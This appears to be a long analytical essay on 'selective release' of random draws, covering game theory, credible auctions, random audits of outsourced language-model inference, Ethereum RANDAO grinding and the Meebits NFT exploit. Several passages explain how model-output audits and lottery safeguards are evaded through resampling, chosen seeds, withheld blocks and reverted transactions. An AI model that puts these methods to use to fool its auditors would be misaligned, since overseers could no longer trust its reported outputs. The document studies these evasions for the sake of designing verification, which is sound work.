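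Repetition is a partial remedy, because players can respond later to what others do now. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a version for players who value the future somewhat less than the present and see only one another's actions.

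Some of the punishments in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof require the punishers to randomise, but a punisher would rather take whichever permitted action gives it the highest immediate payoff. The proof therefore adjusts each punisher's continuation payoff, which is what it can expect from the rest of the game. A punisher that gained from the actions it happened to take gets correspondingly less afterwards, so every action in its mix gives the same total payoff. The other players can see any action outside the mix, and they punish it.

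The same method works for the purchasing company if it serves a stream of one-time customers who can see the names it gave on all earlier orders. Let the discount factor δ, the weight of the next order relative to the present one, be 0.9. In a weighted average per order, the present then counts for 0.1 and the future for 0.9. Suppose the company expects an average of 2 as long as customers trust it. Whenever it names A, a public lottery decides whether trust ends. With probability r, customers revert for good to the one-shot equilibrium, worth 4/3 to the company. Nothing changes when it names B. The company is indifferent between the two names if

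0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × [(1 − r) × 2 + r × 4/3] = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 2,

which gives r = 1/3. Both sides then equal 2. In general, for an action that pays g now, Fudenberg and colleagues use the probability

r = (1 − δ)(g − v) / (δ(v − w)),

where v is the company's average payoff while trust lasts and w its average payoff afterwards.

Under this scheme, an honest company names A on half its orders, so trust ends with probability 1/6 on each order, after six orders on average. This lowers the company's overall payoff from 3 to 2, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that no equilibrium does better for any δ below 1. In outline, let v be the company's highest equilibrium payoff and suppose it exceeds 2. Customers must then sometimes accept on the first order, which they do only if the company names B at least half the time. The company must therefore be willing to name B, which earns at most 2 now and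 at most v per order later. So v ≤ (1 − δ) × 2 + δv, and hence v ≤ 2, which contradicts the assumption.

The company could earn the same 2 by always naming B, with customers threatening to stop trusting it if it ever named A, so it gains nothing by randomising in private. If customers could see the outcome of its randomising device afterwards, it could earn the full 3, provided δ is close enough to 1.

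This loss arises because each customer deals with the company only once and cares only about that order. When all players are long-lived, they need to randomise only while punishing someone. Fudenberg and Maskin show that hiding the probabilities then does not shrink the range of outcomes that patient players can sustain. The loss also disappears if the company gives all periods equal weight over an infinite future, because no finite run of bad luck affects its average.

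### What customers would have to know

The lottery works only if customers set r correctly, which requires knowing the company's discount factor and how much more A pays than B. If customers set r at 1/3 but the discount factor is 0.95, the company strictly prefers B on every order. If the discount factor is 0.8, the company names A every time. A company with a secret commission also has no reason to tell customers how much more A pays.

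Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) show in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that this sensitivity is unavoidable. They look for strategies that remain optimal for every sufficiently patient player, whatever its exact discount factor. When everyone sees all actions, a player following such a strategy can mix only among actions with the same immediate payoff, so it cannot mix A (payoff 4) with B (payoff 2). The restriction tightens as observation gets worse. If players see only a noisy public signal and have no public lottery, then in almost all games they must either avoid randomising or play an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

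Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, show that fixed sequences of actions can replace the public lottery and give patient players the same payoffs. These sequences must reach the required continuation payoffs exactly, because a player who is only nearly indifferent will choose the better action every time. This corrects their 1986 paper, which suggested that approximate payoffs would be enough for an approximate result.

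Even when the company is exactly indifferent, it has no reason to randomise, although it also has no reason not to. A small bonus from supplier A that customers had not allowed for would be enough to give the company a reason not to randomise.

### Tampering that leaves the frequencies unchanged

Customers who can't observe the company's probabilities may still know how often it names each supplier. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, ask when this is enough to keep an informed party honest. In their model, a sender knows a state θ, such as the quality of a car, and sends a message m, and a receiver responds with an action σ(m). The sender has already announced a disclosure policy λ(θ, m), the joint distribution of states and messages. The receiver sees how often each message is sent but not how the sender assigns messages to states.

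The policy is credible if the sender cannot raise its expected payoff,

Σ u(θ, σ(m)) λ′(θ, m),

by switching to any other policy λ′ with the same frequencies of states and messages, while the receiver's responses stay fixed.

In their example of a used-car dealer, 30 of every 100 cars are good and 70 are bad. A buyer gains 1 from a good car and loses 1 on a bad one, so he buys only if the car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer earns 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. If she could commit to a policy, she would do best to pass all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Buyers would buy the 60 cars that passed, and she would earn 120.

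The dealer can do better by failing all the good cars and passing 60 bad ones. Buyers still see 60 passes and 40 fails. The dealer earns 120 from sales and 30 from the good cars she keeps, while every buyer gets a bad car. Lin and Liu show that no credible policy sells any cars in this market. Buyers will buy after seeing a message only if enough of the cars carrying it are good, but the dealer would then gain by swapping some of those good cars with bad cars that carry a different message.

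A school grades good and weak students in the same proportions, and the employer has the same payoffs as the buyer. But the school earns 2 from placing a good student, 1 from placing a weak one and nothing from a student without a job. It earns 90 by passing all 30 good students and 30 weak ones. Passing 60 weak students instead would earn it only 60, so it has no reason to tamper.

The general condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Take any list of state–action pairs (θ₁, a₁), …, (θₖ, aₖ) that occur under the policy, and move each action one place along the list, with the first going to the end. The sender must not gain from the move:

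Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ) ≥ Σ u(θᵢ, aᵢ₊₁), where aₖ₊₁ = a₁.

Lin and Liu prove that a result is achievable without commitment exactly when this holds for every such list and the receiver is willing to take the prescribed actions. For two pairs, the condition only requires that a swap doesn't raise the total payoff. The dealer's policy fails because she earns 2 + 0 = 2 from selling a good car and keeping a bad one, but 1 + 2 = 3 from keeping the good car and selling the bad one.

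For the purchasing company, the state can be the size of the order and the message the supplier's name. Suppose there are 10 large orders and 90 small ones, and supplier A pays the company a commission of 100 for each large order it receives and 10 for each small one. With an honest 20% share, A gets 2 large orders and 18 small ones on average, and the company earns an average of 380. If the company redraws so that A gets all 10 large orders and 10 small ones, it earns 1,100, and A's share is still 20%.

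A flat commission would remove this motive, because any 20 orders would then earn the same amount. Lin and Liu prove a general version of this: if the sender's payoff is the sum of one term that depends only on the state and another that depends only on the action, every policy the receiver is willing to follow is credible. Published frequencies can then replace a binding commitment. Their main model has a very large population, so the frequencies contain no sampling noise. With only 20 orders, a customer cannot insist on exactly four for A without sometimes penalising a company that randomised honestly.

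### Deviations that no single participant can detect

Someone who places one order has no frequencies to compare. Akbarpour and Li (2020) study this situation in *Credible Auctions*, where an auctioneer communicates privately with each bidder. They call a deviation from the announced rules safe if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that honest conduct could have produced it. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation leaves the auctioneer better off than following the rules.

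In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner bid $100, the auctioneer can charge $99 whatever the others bid, since the winner can't rule out a rival bid of $99. A first-price auction is credible because winners pay their own bids, which leaves the auctioneer nothing to misreport. An ascending auction is credible because an auctioneer who invents bids risks driving away the real bidder. Akbarpour and Li prove that, under standard assumptions, a revenue-maximising auction can have any two of three properties but not all three: being credible, taking all bids in a single sealed round, and making honest bidding each bidder's best strategy.

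Akbarpour and Li's main results concern auctioneers who do not randomise, but they extend the definition to those who do. A deviation is then safe if every observation could occur under some honest outcome of the auctioneer's randomisation. Redrawing until the model outputs A is therefore safe. So a randomised rule can be credible only if the party running it is indifferent among the possible draws; otherwise that party could always pick its favourite. They conclude that randomising over rules that are not credible cannot produce one that is.

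The auctioneer in this definition acts alone, whereas supplier A pays the company for its favour. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) defines a stricter condition, strong credibility, which also requires that the auctioneer and one bidder cannot both gain from a secret deal that the other bidders would not detect.

Participants can sometimes expose a safe deviation by sharing information. *Credibility in school choice* (2026) describes measuring auditability by how many students must combine their information to detect a deviation from a school-assignment rule. In the second-price auction, the winner and the true runner-up could together prove the overcharge. Two customers who both received A could not prove a deviation, because an honest company following the original policy of giving A 20% of the time would give it to both of them 4% of the time.

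This gives deterministic rules a practical advantage. As *Mechanism Design and Blockchains* (2020) points out, they can be checked by replaying them, while a lottery also needs randomness that people trust. When Renaissance Florence filled public offices by lot, bribery was so frequent that some offices were in effect sold. *Mechanisms that play a game, not toss a coin* (2023) adds that a one-off random decision is inherently difficult to show to be fair. It replaces the coin with a game in which the participants' best strategy is to play randomly, much as in joint coin tossing in cryptography.

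Auction designers have also tried to limit what the organiser can do unseen. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) studies auctions in which any buyer can send a message to all participants, and describes an earlier two-round cryptographic auction that achieves all three properties under conditions on the buyers' valuations. However, *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that an extension to more complex allocations loses credibility once the constraints on who can win together go beyond a class called matroids.

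### When random audits deter cheating

An auditor doesn't have to check everything if the penalty for cheating is large enough. Suppose an operator gains g by cheating on a job. An auditor examines the job with probability a, detects the cheating with probability p if it does so, and then imposes a penalty F. The expected penalty is a·p·F, so cheating doesn't pay an operator who cares only about average profit if

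a·p·F > g, or F/g > 1/(a·p).

This assumes the operator keeps its gain when the auditor catches it. If it also loses the gain, the required ratio falls by 1.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) apply the condition to a protocol for checking outsourced language models. A worker runs the model, commits to the intermediate results and then proves that a few randomly chosen chunks of the computation are correct. The computation for Llama-2-70B has 163 chunks. The worker always proves the two that connect to the prompt and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. If one of those 161 is incorrect, the audit checks it with probability p = 3/161, or about 1.9%.

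The penalty must then exceed 53.7 (161/3) times the gain if the auditor examines every job, and 537 times the gain if it examines one in ten. Lim and Yong give these numbers as illustrations and stress that the calculation fails if the worker can influence the random choice or submit several sets of commitments for the same job. They also exploited this weakness in an attack that they measured.

In selective resampling, p is near zero for a different reason. Every chunk behind the released answer is correct, so an auditor could prove all 163 and find no errors. Lim and Yong's system avoids the problem because its model always chooses the most likely token, which leaves no random draws to select among. A replay audit also passes every time if the company chooses its own seeds. Neither a 100% audit rate nor a larger penalty helps, because a·p·F is zero whenever p is. Raising p requires evidence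 from outside the released answer and its seed, such as frequencies over many orders or a record of the discarded draws.

If the auditor fined the company every time it named A, an honest company would have to pay too. If the fine were smaller than the commission, the company would still redraw to get A, and if it were larger, the company would redraw to avoid A. Only a fine equal to the commission would leave the company indifferent, so the auditor would again need to know the company's private gain. A penalty for proven cheating need not be exact, because honest companies never pay it and the auditor can safely set it higher than necessary.

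If someone else fixed the seed in advance, the probability p that an audit detects resampling would be close to 1. Auditing one order in ten would then deter resampling if the penalty were just over ten times the gain.

### Can incentives replace verification?

Some of these results suggest that verification is unnecessary if the incentives are right. Akbarpour and Li cite the economist William Vickrey's remark that the first-price auction is "automatically self-policing". A purchasing company that earned the same fee whichever supplier it named would have no reason to pay for extra draws, and its customers would have no need to inspect its seeds. Removing the operator's interest in the result, where possible, is probably the cheapest solution. But outsiders would still have to verify that the interest is gone, and a secret commission may be as hard to find as a discarded draw.

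Threats of future punishment work less well when stakes vary. In the repeated game with δ = 0.9, suppose one unexpected order is ten times the usual size, so A pays 40 and B pays 20. Even if naming A were certain to end the customers' trust, the company would get 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 4/3 = 5.2 from naming A and only 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 from naming B. The threat fails for any single order more than three times the usual size.

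Audits have the same weakness. Suppose the seed is fixed in advance, p is 1, and the penalty is 20 times the gain from cheating on an ordinary order. Auditing one order in ten then deters cheating only on orders where the gain is less than twice the ordinary gain. If the gain is 50 times the ordinary gain, the company would still profit from cheating even if it were certain to be audited. The auditor has to scale the penalty to the gain from cheating on each order, and the company must be able to pay it.

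Few interactions are also a problem. If δ is the probability that another order will follow, and the company otherwise values all orders equally, the lottery in the example works only when δ is at least 3/4. This means the company must expect at least four orders in total, including the present one. If the final order is known in advance, the scheme fails, because no future punishment can influence that order and so customers have nothing to threaten on the one before it. The only equilibrium in the purchasing game is then to repeat the one-shot result. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance that a player is irrational can restore cooperation in a long game with a fixed end. But by varying the kind of irrationality, they can support almost any outcome that the infinite game allows, so a customer can't use the theory to predict which one will occur.

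Auditors also have few chances to catch a cheating worker in a short relationship. At Lim and Yong's detection rate of 3/161, 37 independent audits would have an even chance of catching a worker that cheats every time, and ten would have about a 17% chance.

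## Blockchains: models and measurements of randomness grinding

Proof-of-stake blockchains do not have the short relationships and unknown probabilities that help make resampling hard to catch elsewhere. Their lotteries run every few minutes for years, the results are public, and anyone can calculate the odds under honest play. Researchers have therefore been able to compute the most a grinder could gain and to check whether large operators have tried grinding.

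### Why proof of stake needs a lottery

A blockchain grows one block of transactions at a time. The producer of each block earns fees and a reward, so the method of choosing producers has to be fair. In Bitcoin, producers compete by computing hashes, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Proof of stake replaces this race with a lottery in which a participant's chance is proportional to its stake, the amount of the chain's currency it has locked up. Alpturer and Weinberg (2024) give two requirements for the lottery's randomness: everyone must be able to verify that nobody rigged it, and nobody may know the winner beforehand.

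Since the participants don't trust one another, the chain has to supply this randomness itself, and its own contents are the obvious source. Suppose the hash of the latest block picks the next producer. The current producer decides which transactions to include and in what order, and every variation gives a new hash. If it holds 1% of the stake, each variation has a 0.01 probability of winning it the next lottery, so it needs 100 variations on average and 459 for a 99% chance of winning. An ordinary computer can try that many in a fraction of a second. The producer can then do the same with its next block, and so keep producing blocks indefinitely.

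This is the original form of stake grinding. Only computing power limits the number of attempts, just as it limits how many times an operator can redraw from a language model.

### Taking away free choices

The first version of Ouroboros, the family of protocols behind the Cardano blockchain, used joint coin tossing instead. Each participant picks a random value and publishes a commitment to it. After everyone has committed, the participants open their commitments and combine the values into a seed. *A solution for scalable randomness* (2017), a post by Cardano's developer IOHK, explains that the seed is random if even one participant is honest. Trying many values no longer helps, because each participant must commit to a value before seeing the others.

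The last participant to open its commitment can still compute the seed before anyone else and go silent if it dislikes the result. Ouroboros counters this with verifiable secret sharing. Each participant splits its value into shares, gives one to every other participant and lets anyone check that the shares are valid. If a participant later goes silent, the others pool their shares to rebuild its value and finish the toss.

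The protection requires an honest majority, because a coalition with more than half the shares could rebuild the honest participants' values early. It also used to require much more computation. With 1,000 participants, checking one participant's shares took about 504,000 modular exponentiations (a slow cryptographic operation) in the best scheme before IOHK's, compared with 5,000 in IOHK's.

Do, Tran and Le (2024), in *RANDAO-based RNG*, proposed secret sharing for Ethereum and found a trade-off in how many shares should be required to rebuild the seed. If the number is low, a few dishonest producers can pool their shares and learn the seed early, but if it is high, a few absent producers can leave the network without a seed.

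Algorand and *Ouroboros Praos* (David, Gaži and colleagues, 2017) use verifiable random functions (VRFs), which give each account exactly one valid value for the current seed. But one owner may hold many accounts and need not release every value.

In Algorand-type protocols, the account with the lowest value leads the round, and its value sets the next seed. a16z crypto's *Manipulating leader selection in BFT protocols*, a summary of a talk by Weinberg, describes the remaining attack. An owner whose accounts hold several of the lowest values works out which seed each would produce and broadcasts only the value that gives the most favourable seed. In Praos, the VRF values in an epoch's blocks jointly determine the next seed, so a producer can influence it by withholding a block or choosing which of two competing branches to extend.

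A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a set amount of time to compute, however many processors one has, yet anyone can check the result quickly. If the network passes the combined contributions through a VDF that takes an hour, and a producer has only seconds to decide whether to publish, the producer must decide without knowing the result. It can still withhold its contribution, but it would lose a reward and gain nothing on average.

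Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025), in *Forking the RANDAO*, note that a well-chosen delay removes the bias even when most participants are dishonest, but that verifiable delay functions (VDFs) have severe hardware requirements. Do and colleagues add that Ethereum would have to fall back on its existing method if none of the special machines for running VDFs were online. Wahrstätter (2023), in *Selfish Mixing and RANDAO Manipulation*, reported that there were no concrete plans to add a VDF to Ethereum.

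Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, keep the simple commitments but randomise who opens last. Each participant hashes its secret twice and publishes the outer hash. All participants then reveal their inner hashes, which together determine the order in which they open their secrets. A participant with 2 of 10 places has a 20% chance of opening last, and can't arrange this in advance.

The last participant can still refuse to reveal their value. In a plain commit-and-reveal scheme this halts the process, and if the system then starts a new round, the refusal leads to another random draw. Lee and Gee require a deposit to discourage refusal, but leave the security proofs and economic analysis to future work.

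### How Ethereum's RANDAO works

Ethereum divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each lasting 12 seconds, and assigns one producer to each slot. Its randomness beacon, RANDAO, is what eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical guide, calls an accumulator, because each block adds a contribution to a running value:

1. The producer signs the number of the current epoch with its private key. The signature scheme allows only one valid signature for each key and message.
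2. It puts the signature in its block, and the other participants check it against the producer's public key.
3. Everyone hashes the signature and combines the hash with the running value by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ.
4. If the producer publishes no block in time, the running value stays as it was.
5. The value at the end of epoch e determines the 32 producers of epoch e + 2.

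The signature is unique and covers only the epoch number, so changing the block's contents does not affect the lottery. Another loophole was to add or remove stake after seeing a seed. According to notes on Ethereum's specification, a delay on joining and leaving prevents this, because other producers mix in several epochs of unknown contributions before the change takes effect.

A producer's only remaining choice is whether to publish or withhold its contribution. Withholding is useless if an honest producer comes later in the epoch, because that producer's contribution randomizes the value again. An operator's influence therefore depends on its tail, the unbroken run of slots it holds at the end of an epoch. With a tail of k slots, the operator can publish or withhold each of k contributions and so choose among 2ᵏ final values.

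### Two slots, four outcomes

Suppose an operator has 20% of the stake, so it expects 6.4 slots per epoch, and holds slots 31 and 32. After slot 30 the running value is R. The operator knows its own keys, so it already knows the two hashes a and b that its blocks would contribute. In a four-bit miniature, let R = 0110, a = 1011 and b = 0101. For each possible final value, the operator looks up the list of future producers and counts its own slots. The counts below are invented for illustration:

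| Slot 31 | Slot 32 | Final value | Slots won | New tail | Blocks lost | Net | Net plus value of tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Publish | R⊕a⊕b = 1000 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6.00 |
| Publish | Withhold | R⊕a = 1101 | 8 | 0 | 1 | **7** | 7.00 |
| Withhold | Publish | R⊕b = 0011 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.90 |
| Withhold | Withhold | R = 0110 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | **7.66** |

An operator that looks only at the next lottery publishes in slot 31 and withholds in slot 32. One that plans further ahead withholds both blocks, because the new tail lets it manipulate again. The last column uses Alpturer and Weinberg's figures for a 20% stake, in which a tail of one slot is worth 0.90 blocks and a tail of two is worth 1.66.

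The average gain from this position is easy to calculate if the operator ignores future tails. Let X₁ to X₄ be its slot counts under the four outcomes, each following a binomial distribution with 32 trials and probability 0.2. The operator gets the largest of X₁, X₂ − 1, X₃ − 1 and X₄ − 2. If F(m) is the probability that one count is at most m, the largest is at most m with probability

F(m) · F(m + 1)² · F(m + 2).

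This gives an average of 7.9 blocks instead of 6.4. If withholding lost no blocks, the best of four counts would average 8.8, so the lost blocks reduce the potential gain by more than a third.

The operator can also sell the choice. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a contract for such sales, which it describes as the first practical implementation of a RANDAO bribery market. The holder of a tail reveals its k contributions, others bid for the outcomes they prefer, and the holder carries out the outcome with the highest total bid. A commission from supplier A would give the purchasing company a similar financial motive.

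### What an optimal manipulator gains

A 20% operator holds the last slot in only 20% of epochs and the last two in 4%, so its average gain is much smaller than in the example. Alpturer and Weinberg computed the maximum average gain by modelling the game as a Markov decision process, in which an operator moves between states and collects rewards that depend on its choices. The full state would list every lottery outcome the operator can foresee, which is far too much to compute. But to choose optimally, the operator needs to know only how many slots each outcome brings, how many blocks it must give up to get that outcome, and how long the new tail will be. This reduces the state to the tail's length, from 0 to 32, and a laptop can then find the optimal strategy in fewer than ten rounds of improvement.

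Nagy and colleagues added forking, in which the operator removes another producer's contribution to the randomness. Suppose the operator holds slot 31 and the first slot of the next epoch, and an honest producer holds slot 32. The operator builds its first block in secret, has its own validators (the staking accounts that produce blocks and vote on them) vote for it, and then publishes it with the second block on top. If the operator holds a share α of the stake, the secret branch has a weight of 2α + 0.4, from two rounds of the operator's votes and a temporary bonus of 0.4 for a timely block. The honest branch has a weight of 1 − α. The secret branch therefore wins if α is at least 0.2, and the chain loses the honest block and its contribution.

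| Stake | Share of blocks with optimal withholding | Relative gain | Share with withholding and forking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.001% | 0.1% | 1.001% |
| 5% | 5.048% | 1.0% | 5.048% |
| 10% | 10.188% | 1.9% | 10.188% |
| 20% | 20.678% | 3.4% | 20.958% |
| 30% | 31.452% | 4.8% | 32.836% |
| 40% | 42.624% | 6.6% | 47.495% |

With 20% of the stake, a manipulator gains roughly one extra block every half-hour by withholding. Alpturer and Weinberg cite a gain from 10% to between 10.08% and 10.15% in Algorand-type protocols. The figures contradict a 2018 estimate, repeated by Do and colleagues, that an attacker with 36% of the stake could take over Ethereum's lottery completely. The withholding results are exact within the model, which assumes a single manipulator and equally valuable blocks. Nagy and colleagues could not prove that their forking strategy is optimal, so the last column shows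 the best attack known.

### When some blocks are worth more

Producers also profit from choosing and ordering transactions. This income, called maximal extractable value (MEV), varies from block to block. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) extend the calculation to rewards that depend on the pattern of blocks an operator produces. Exact computation becomes impractical, so they estimate the transitions by sampling and cut off very long tails. Counting the cut-off tails first as worthless and then as maximally valuable gives lower and upper bounds.

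They tried three reward schemes. In the first, 40% of a missed block's reward passes to the next block, so a manipulator that skips one block and produces the next recovers part of the loss. In the second, k consecutive blocks pay k√k instead of k. The third adds a bonus of 10 for at least five consecutive blocks, to cover cases such as an operator needing a long run to manipulate a price feed.

With 15% of the stake, optimal manipulation raises income by 2.7% if all blocks pay the same, by about as much with the carry-over, by 3.2% under the k√k scheme, and by 3.1% with the bonus. The differences grow with stake. At 30%, the gain is 4.8% with equal rewards and more than 10% with the bonus. Alpturer and colleagues present these schemes as illustrations and note that systematic profits from consecutive blocks are currently weak on Ethereum.

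A manipulator that wants one particular slot can do far better than these averages suggest. With 25% of the stake and a tail of two, it has a 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ ≈ 68% chance that at least one of the four outcomes assigns it that slot. It can also start several epochs earlier and use each tail to obtain the next. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calculates that operators who temporarily combine 33% of the validators could secure a chosen slot 99.5% of the time.

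Alpturer and colleagues examined two remedies. One is to lengthen epochs, which reduces the relative gain under every reward scheme because the same tail influences a smaller part of the total. The other is to fine operators for missing any of an epoch's last eight slots. The fine is higher for later slots and rises with the number of misses. It is scaled by a parameter κ, so missing only the last slot costs 1.125κ, missing the last two costs 2.344κ, and missing all eight costs 9κ. A large enough κ makes honesty essentially optimal, but the κ required is larger for operators with more stake. Small honest operators miss 1–2% of their slots by accident, but these misses are scattered, so most cost them little or nothing.

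### Have large operators done it?

Wahrstätter looked at opportunities that operators had not used. Lido, a staking service with about 30% of all validators at the time, had twice held the last eight slots of an epoch. For one of these epochs, 184,869, Wahrstätter simulated all 256 possible choices of which blocks to publish. Lido had published all eight and received 7 slots two epochs later. Withholding four would have given it 16 slots, or 12 after subtracting the lost blocks. But Lido consists of some 30 independent operators, who would have had to coordinate.

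Coinbase, an exchange that controls its own validators, had less to gain. In the first week of July 2023 it could have added 7 blocks to an expected total of about 3,528, counting only epochs in which it held at least the last two slots.

Manipulation should leave a pattern of missed blocks. Nagy and colleagues estimate that an optimal manipulator with 20% of the stake would miss roughly one slot in 340, or one every 11 epochs, and that these misses would all fall in tails. Alpturer and Weinberg counted missed blocks by position over about 125,000 epochs. On average, producers missed 0.95% of slots, or about one in every 105 epochs for any given position. The rate was higher in the first three slots and slightly higher around slots 25 and 26, for technical reasons, but not at the end of the epoch. However, this count pools all operators, and a careful manipulator could deliberately miss some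 earlier blocks to even out the rates. Whether any profitable strategy could produce the same miss rate in every slot is an open question.

Nagy and colleagues tested individual operators on data from 22 September 2022 to 1 October 2024, using public lists that match validators to their owners. Lido had 47,694 opportunities to manipulate by withholding blocks. They found that Lido published its whole tail in 12,883 cases where it should have withheld at least one block.

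Nagy and colleagues ran two tests. The first covered epochs in which an operator published its whole tail. A manipulator publishes its whole tail only when the result favours it, so its slot counts two epochs later would be too high. For each of seven operators, they compared these counts with the binomial distribution that its stake implies. The p-values ranged from 0.055 to 0.852, so no deviation was significant at the 5% level.

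The second test covered epochs in which the operator missed at least one block of its tail. An observer can't compute the outcome that the operator avoided, because it depends on a signature that the operator never published. A deliberate miss therefore looks just like a network failure. But deliberate misses should be followed by unusually good lotteries, and these were not:

| Operator | Epochs with a missed tail block | Slots won two epochs later | Expected slots | Standard deviation | p-value |
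|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 80 | 746 | 752.2 | 23.0 | 0.606 |
| Coinbase | 71 | 222 | 228.3 | 14.3 | 0.671 |

The data are much stronger evidence against systematic manipulation than against occasional manipulation. An operator of Lido's size that deliberately misses a single last slot wins about two more slots than average. If all 80 misses had been deliberate, Lido would have won about 160 more slots than expected, an excess of about seven standard deviations. Eight deliberate misses would have produced an excess of about 16 slots, which chance could easily explain.

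Forking leaves better evidence because the honest producer has already published the contribution that the attacker removes, so anyone can compute the lottery with and without it. Nagy and colleagues found only two such cases that benefited Lido, and in each it received 8 slots instead of 7.

### Grinding over many epochs

Each lottery also determines who can grind the next one. With 20% of the stake, an operator has a 4% chance of getting a tail of at least two slots from a single random outcome. If it has such a tail, it can choose among four outcomes, and the chance that at least one produces another such tail is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. An operator could accept a worse result now to get more choices later, and repeat this over many epochs.

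This advantage fades in RANDAO. An operator with a tail of k slots can choose among 2ᵏ outcomes, each of which gives it a tail at least as long with probability αᵏ. By the union bound, its chance of keeping a tail of at least k slots is at most (2α)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows if α is below one half. When α is 20%, an operator with a tail of four slots has a less than 3% chance of getting another of at least four.

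Ouroboros Praos is harder to analyse because a producer can choose among branches as well as withhold blocks. In *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons*, Gaži, Quader and Russell (2025) developed a general method for analysing beacons whose output seeds the next epoch. They define a beacon's grinding capacity as, roughly, the amount of grinding it allows when its seed is uniformly random. They prove that if large capacities are rare enough, the output stays hard to predict, even for someone who knows all earlier outputs. They measure this unpredictability by smooth min-entropy, which is min-entropy after ignoring events of very small probability.

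The condition on rare events controls the compounding. An attacker can use today's choices to look for a seed that offers unusually many choices tomorrow. But having n candidate seeds makes finding such a seed at most n times as likely, so if these seeds are rare enough, finding one remains unlikely. Gaži and colleagues applied the method to Praos by using the structure of its competing longest chains to bound how much grinding those chains permit.

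They conclude that Praos's beacon is secure against an attacker with up to about 12% of the stake, even one with unlimited computing power for grinding. This is a new kind of guarantee for the protocol. Proving security above 12% would need another argument, such as a limit on how many candidates an attacker can evaluate, but the result doesn't imply that Praos fails there.

Cardano's developers have proposed a change that would make an attacker run a slow computation for each seed they compare. *Introducing Ouroboros Phalanx*, from IOG (formerly IOHK), describes an extension of Praos that adds these computations, called VDFs, and spreads the generation of randomness across epochs.

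IOG also expects transactions to settle up to 30% faster. Users have to wait until the chance of a reversal, multiplied by the number of seeds an attacker can try, is negligible, so reducing that number shortens the wait. As of June 2026, the formal proposal, Cardano's *Ouroboros Phalanx*, still had the status "Proposed" and listed no implementors.

### From blocks to model outputs

The holder of a tail and the operator of a language model can both compute several valid results, inspect them and release only a favourable one. The history of stake grinding also suggests that AI operators who had to derive each seed from a VRF and an order number could still withhold an answer and ask the customer to resubmit the order under a new number.

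A model operator can make far more draws than a staker. It can redraw on every order, as many times as it can afford. A staker can choose only when the lottery assigns it the end of an epoch, and it needs another slot there each time it doubles its options. A staker with 20% of the stake that could choose freely among four outcomes in every epoch would win 37% more blocks than an honest one. Under Ethereum's actual rules, optimal withholding would win it 3.4% more.

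The costs also differ, because a staker that withholds a block loses the income from it, while a model operator that discards an answer loses only what it paid to compute it. The purchasing company in the earlier example paid for about 3.5 extra model runs per order. If a run costs a fraction of a cent, even a small commission covers them.

A withheld block also leaves a gap at a known position in a permanent public record. Observers can't prove why the block is missing, but they can count the gaps, identify the operator responsible and check what it won afterwards. A model operator's discarded draws normally leave no public trace, so outsiders don't know how many there were. A customer can still compare the released answers with the declared probabilities, but this corresponds only to the first of Nagy and colleagues' two tests.

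The clean record of large Ethereum operators is therefore weak evidence about how AI operators would behave. Ethereum's operators could have gained a few percent from manipulation, in full view of people looking for it, and Wahrstätter mentions that it could also have damaged their reputation. An AI operator can gain much more from resampling, at lower cost and with much less risk of being noticed.

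## Case reports of selective release

Outside the lottery for block producers, people have repeated a chance process and kept the result they liked, especially when redrawing took little money or effort and one good result was valuable. The documented examples come from a sale of digital collectibles, a public ranking of language models and the random assignment of judges.

### A purchase that the buyer can undo

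In May 2021 Larva Labs released Meebits, cartoon characters sold as non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital items whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain, gave each new owner a random token. Some tokens had rarer traits than others and were worth far more. The contract pointed to a file listing every token's traits by number, so anyone who knew a token's number could tell how rare it was.

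An Ethereum transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If a step fails, the network can undo the whole transaction, and the sender loses only the processing fee, known as gas. *Analysis of the Meebits exploit*, a developer's reconstruction based on the contract's code, shows how one collector used this. The collector wrote a second contract that claimed a Meebit token, checked its number against a list of rare ones and deliberately failed if the number was not on the list. The common token then went back into the pool, and the collector could try again. According to *Understanding the Meebits Exploit*, a forum post by someone who works on the Chainlink project, the Meebits contract computed its random number partly from the time of the current block, so a later attempt gave a new number.

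Larva Labs had set a limit that should have prevented this. The collector was taking part in an early round in which owners of two older collections, CryptoPunks and Autoglyphs, could claim one Meebit for each token they held. But the contract recorded the claim in the same transaction as the draw, so reverting the transaction also erased the record of the claim. The collector could therefore draw any number of times with a single CryptoPunk, which they had bought for the purpose.

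The collector drew a rare token, number 16647, in less than an hour. MyCrypto, a maker of wallet software, counts more than 300 attempts and repeats the collector's claim to have spent $20,000 an hour on fees. The token sold for 200 ether, then worth about $750,000. If the claim is right, the redraws cost less than 3% of the sale price, not counting the price of the CryptoPunk. The collector bought another CryptoPunk to try again, but Larva Labs paused the round less than three hours after the attempts began.

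MyCrypto notes that Meebits "were still assigned completely at random". That is true of every draw, but not of the token the collector kept.

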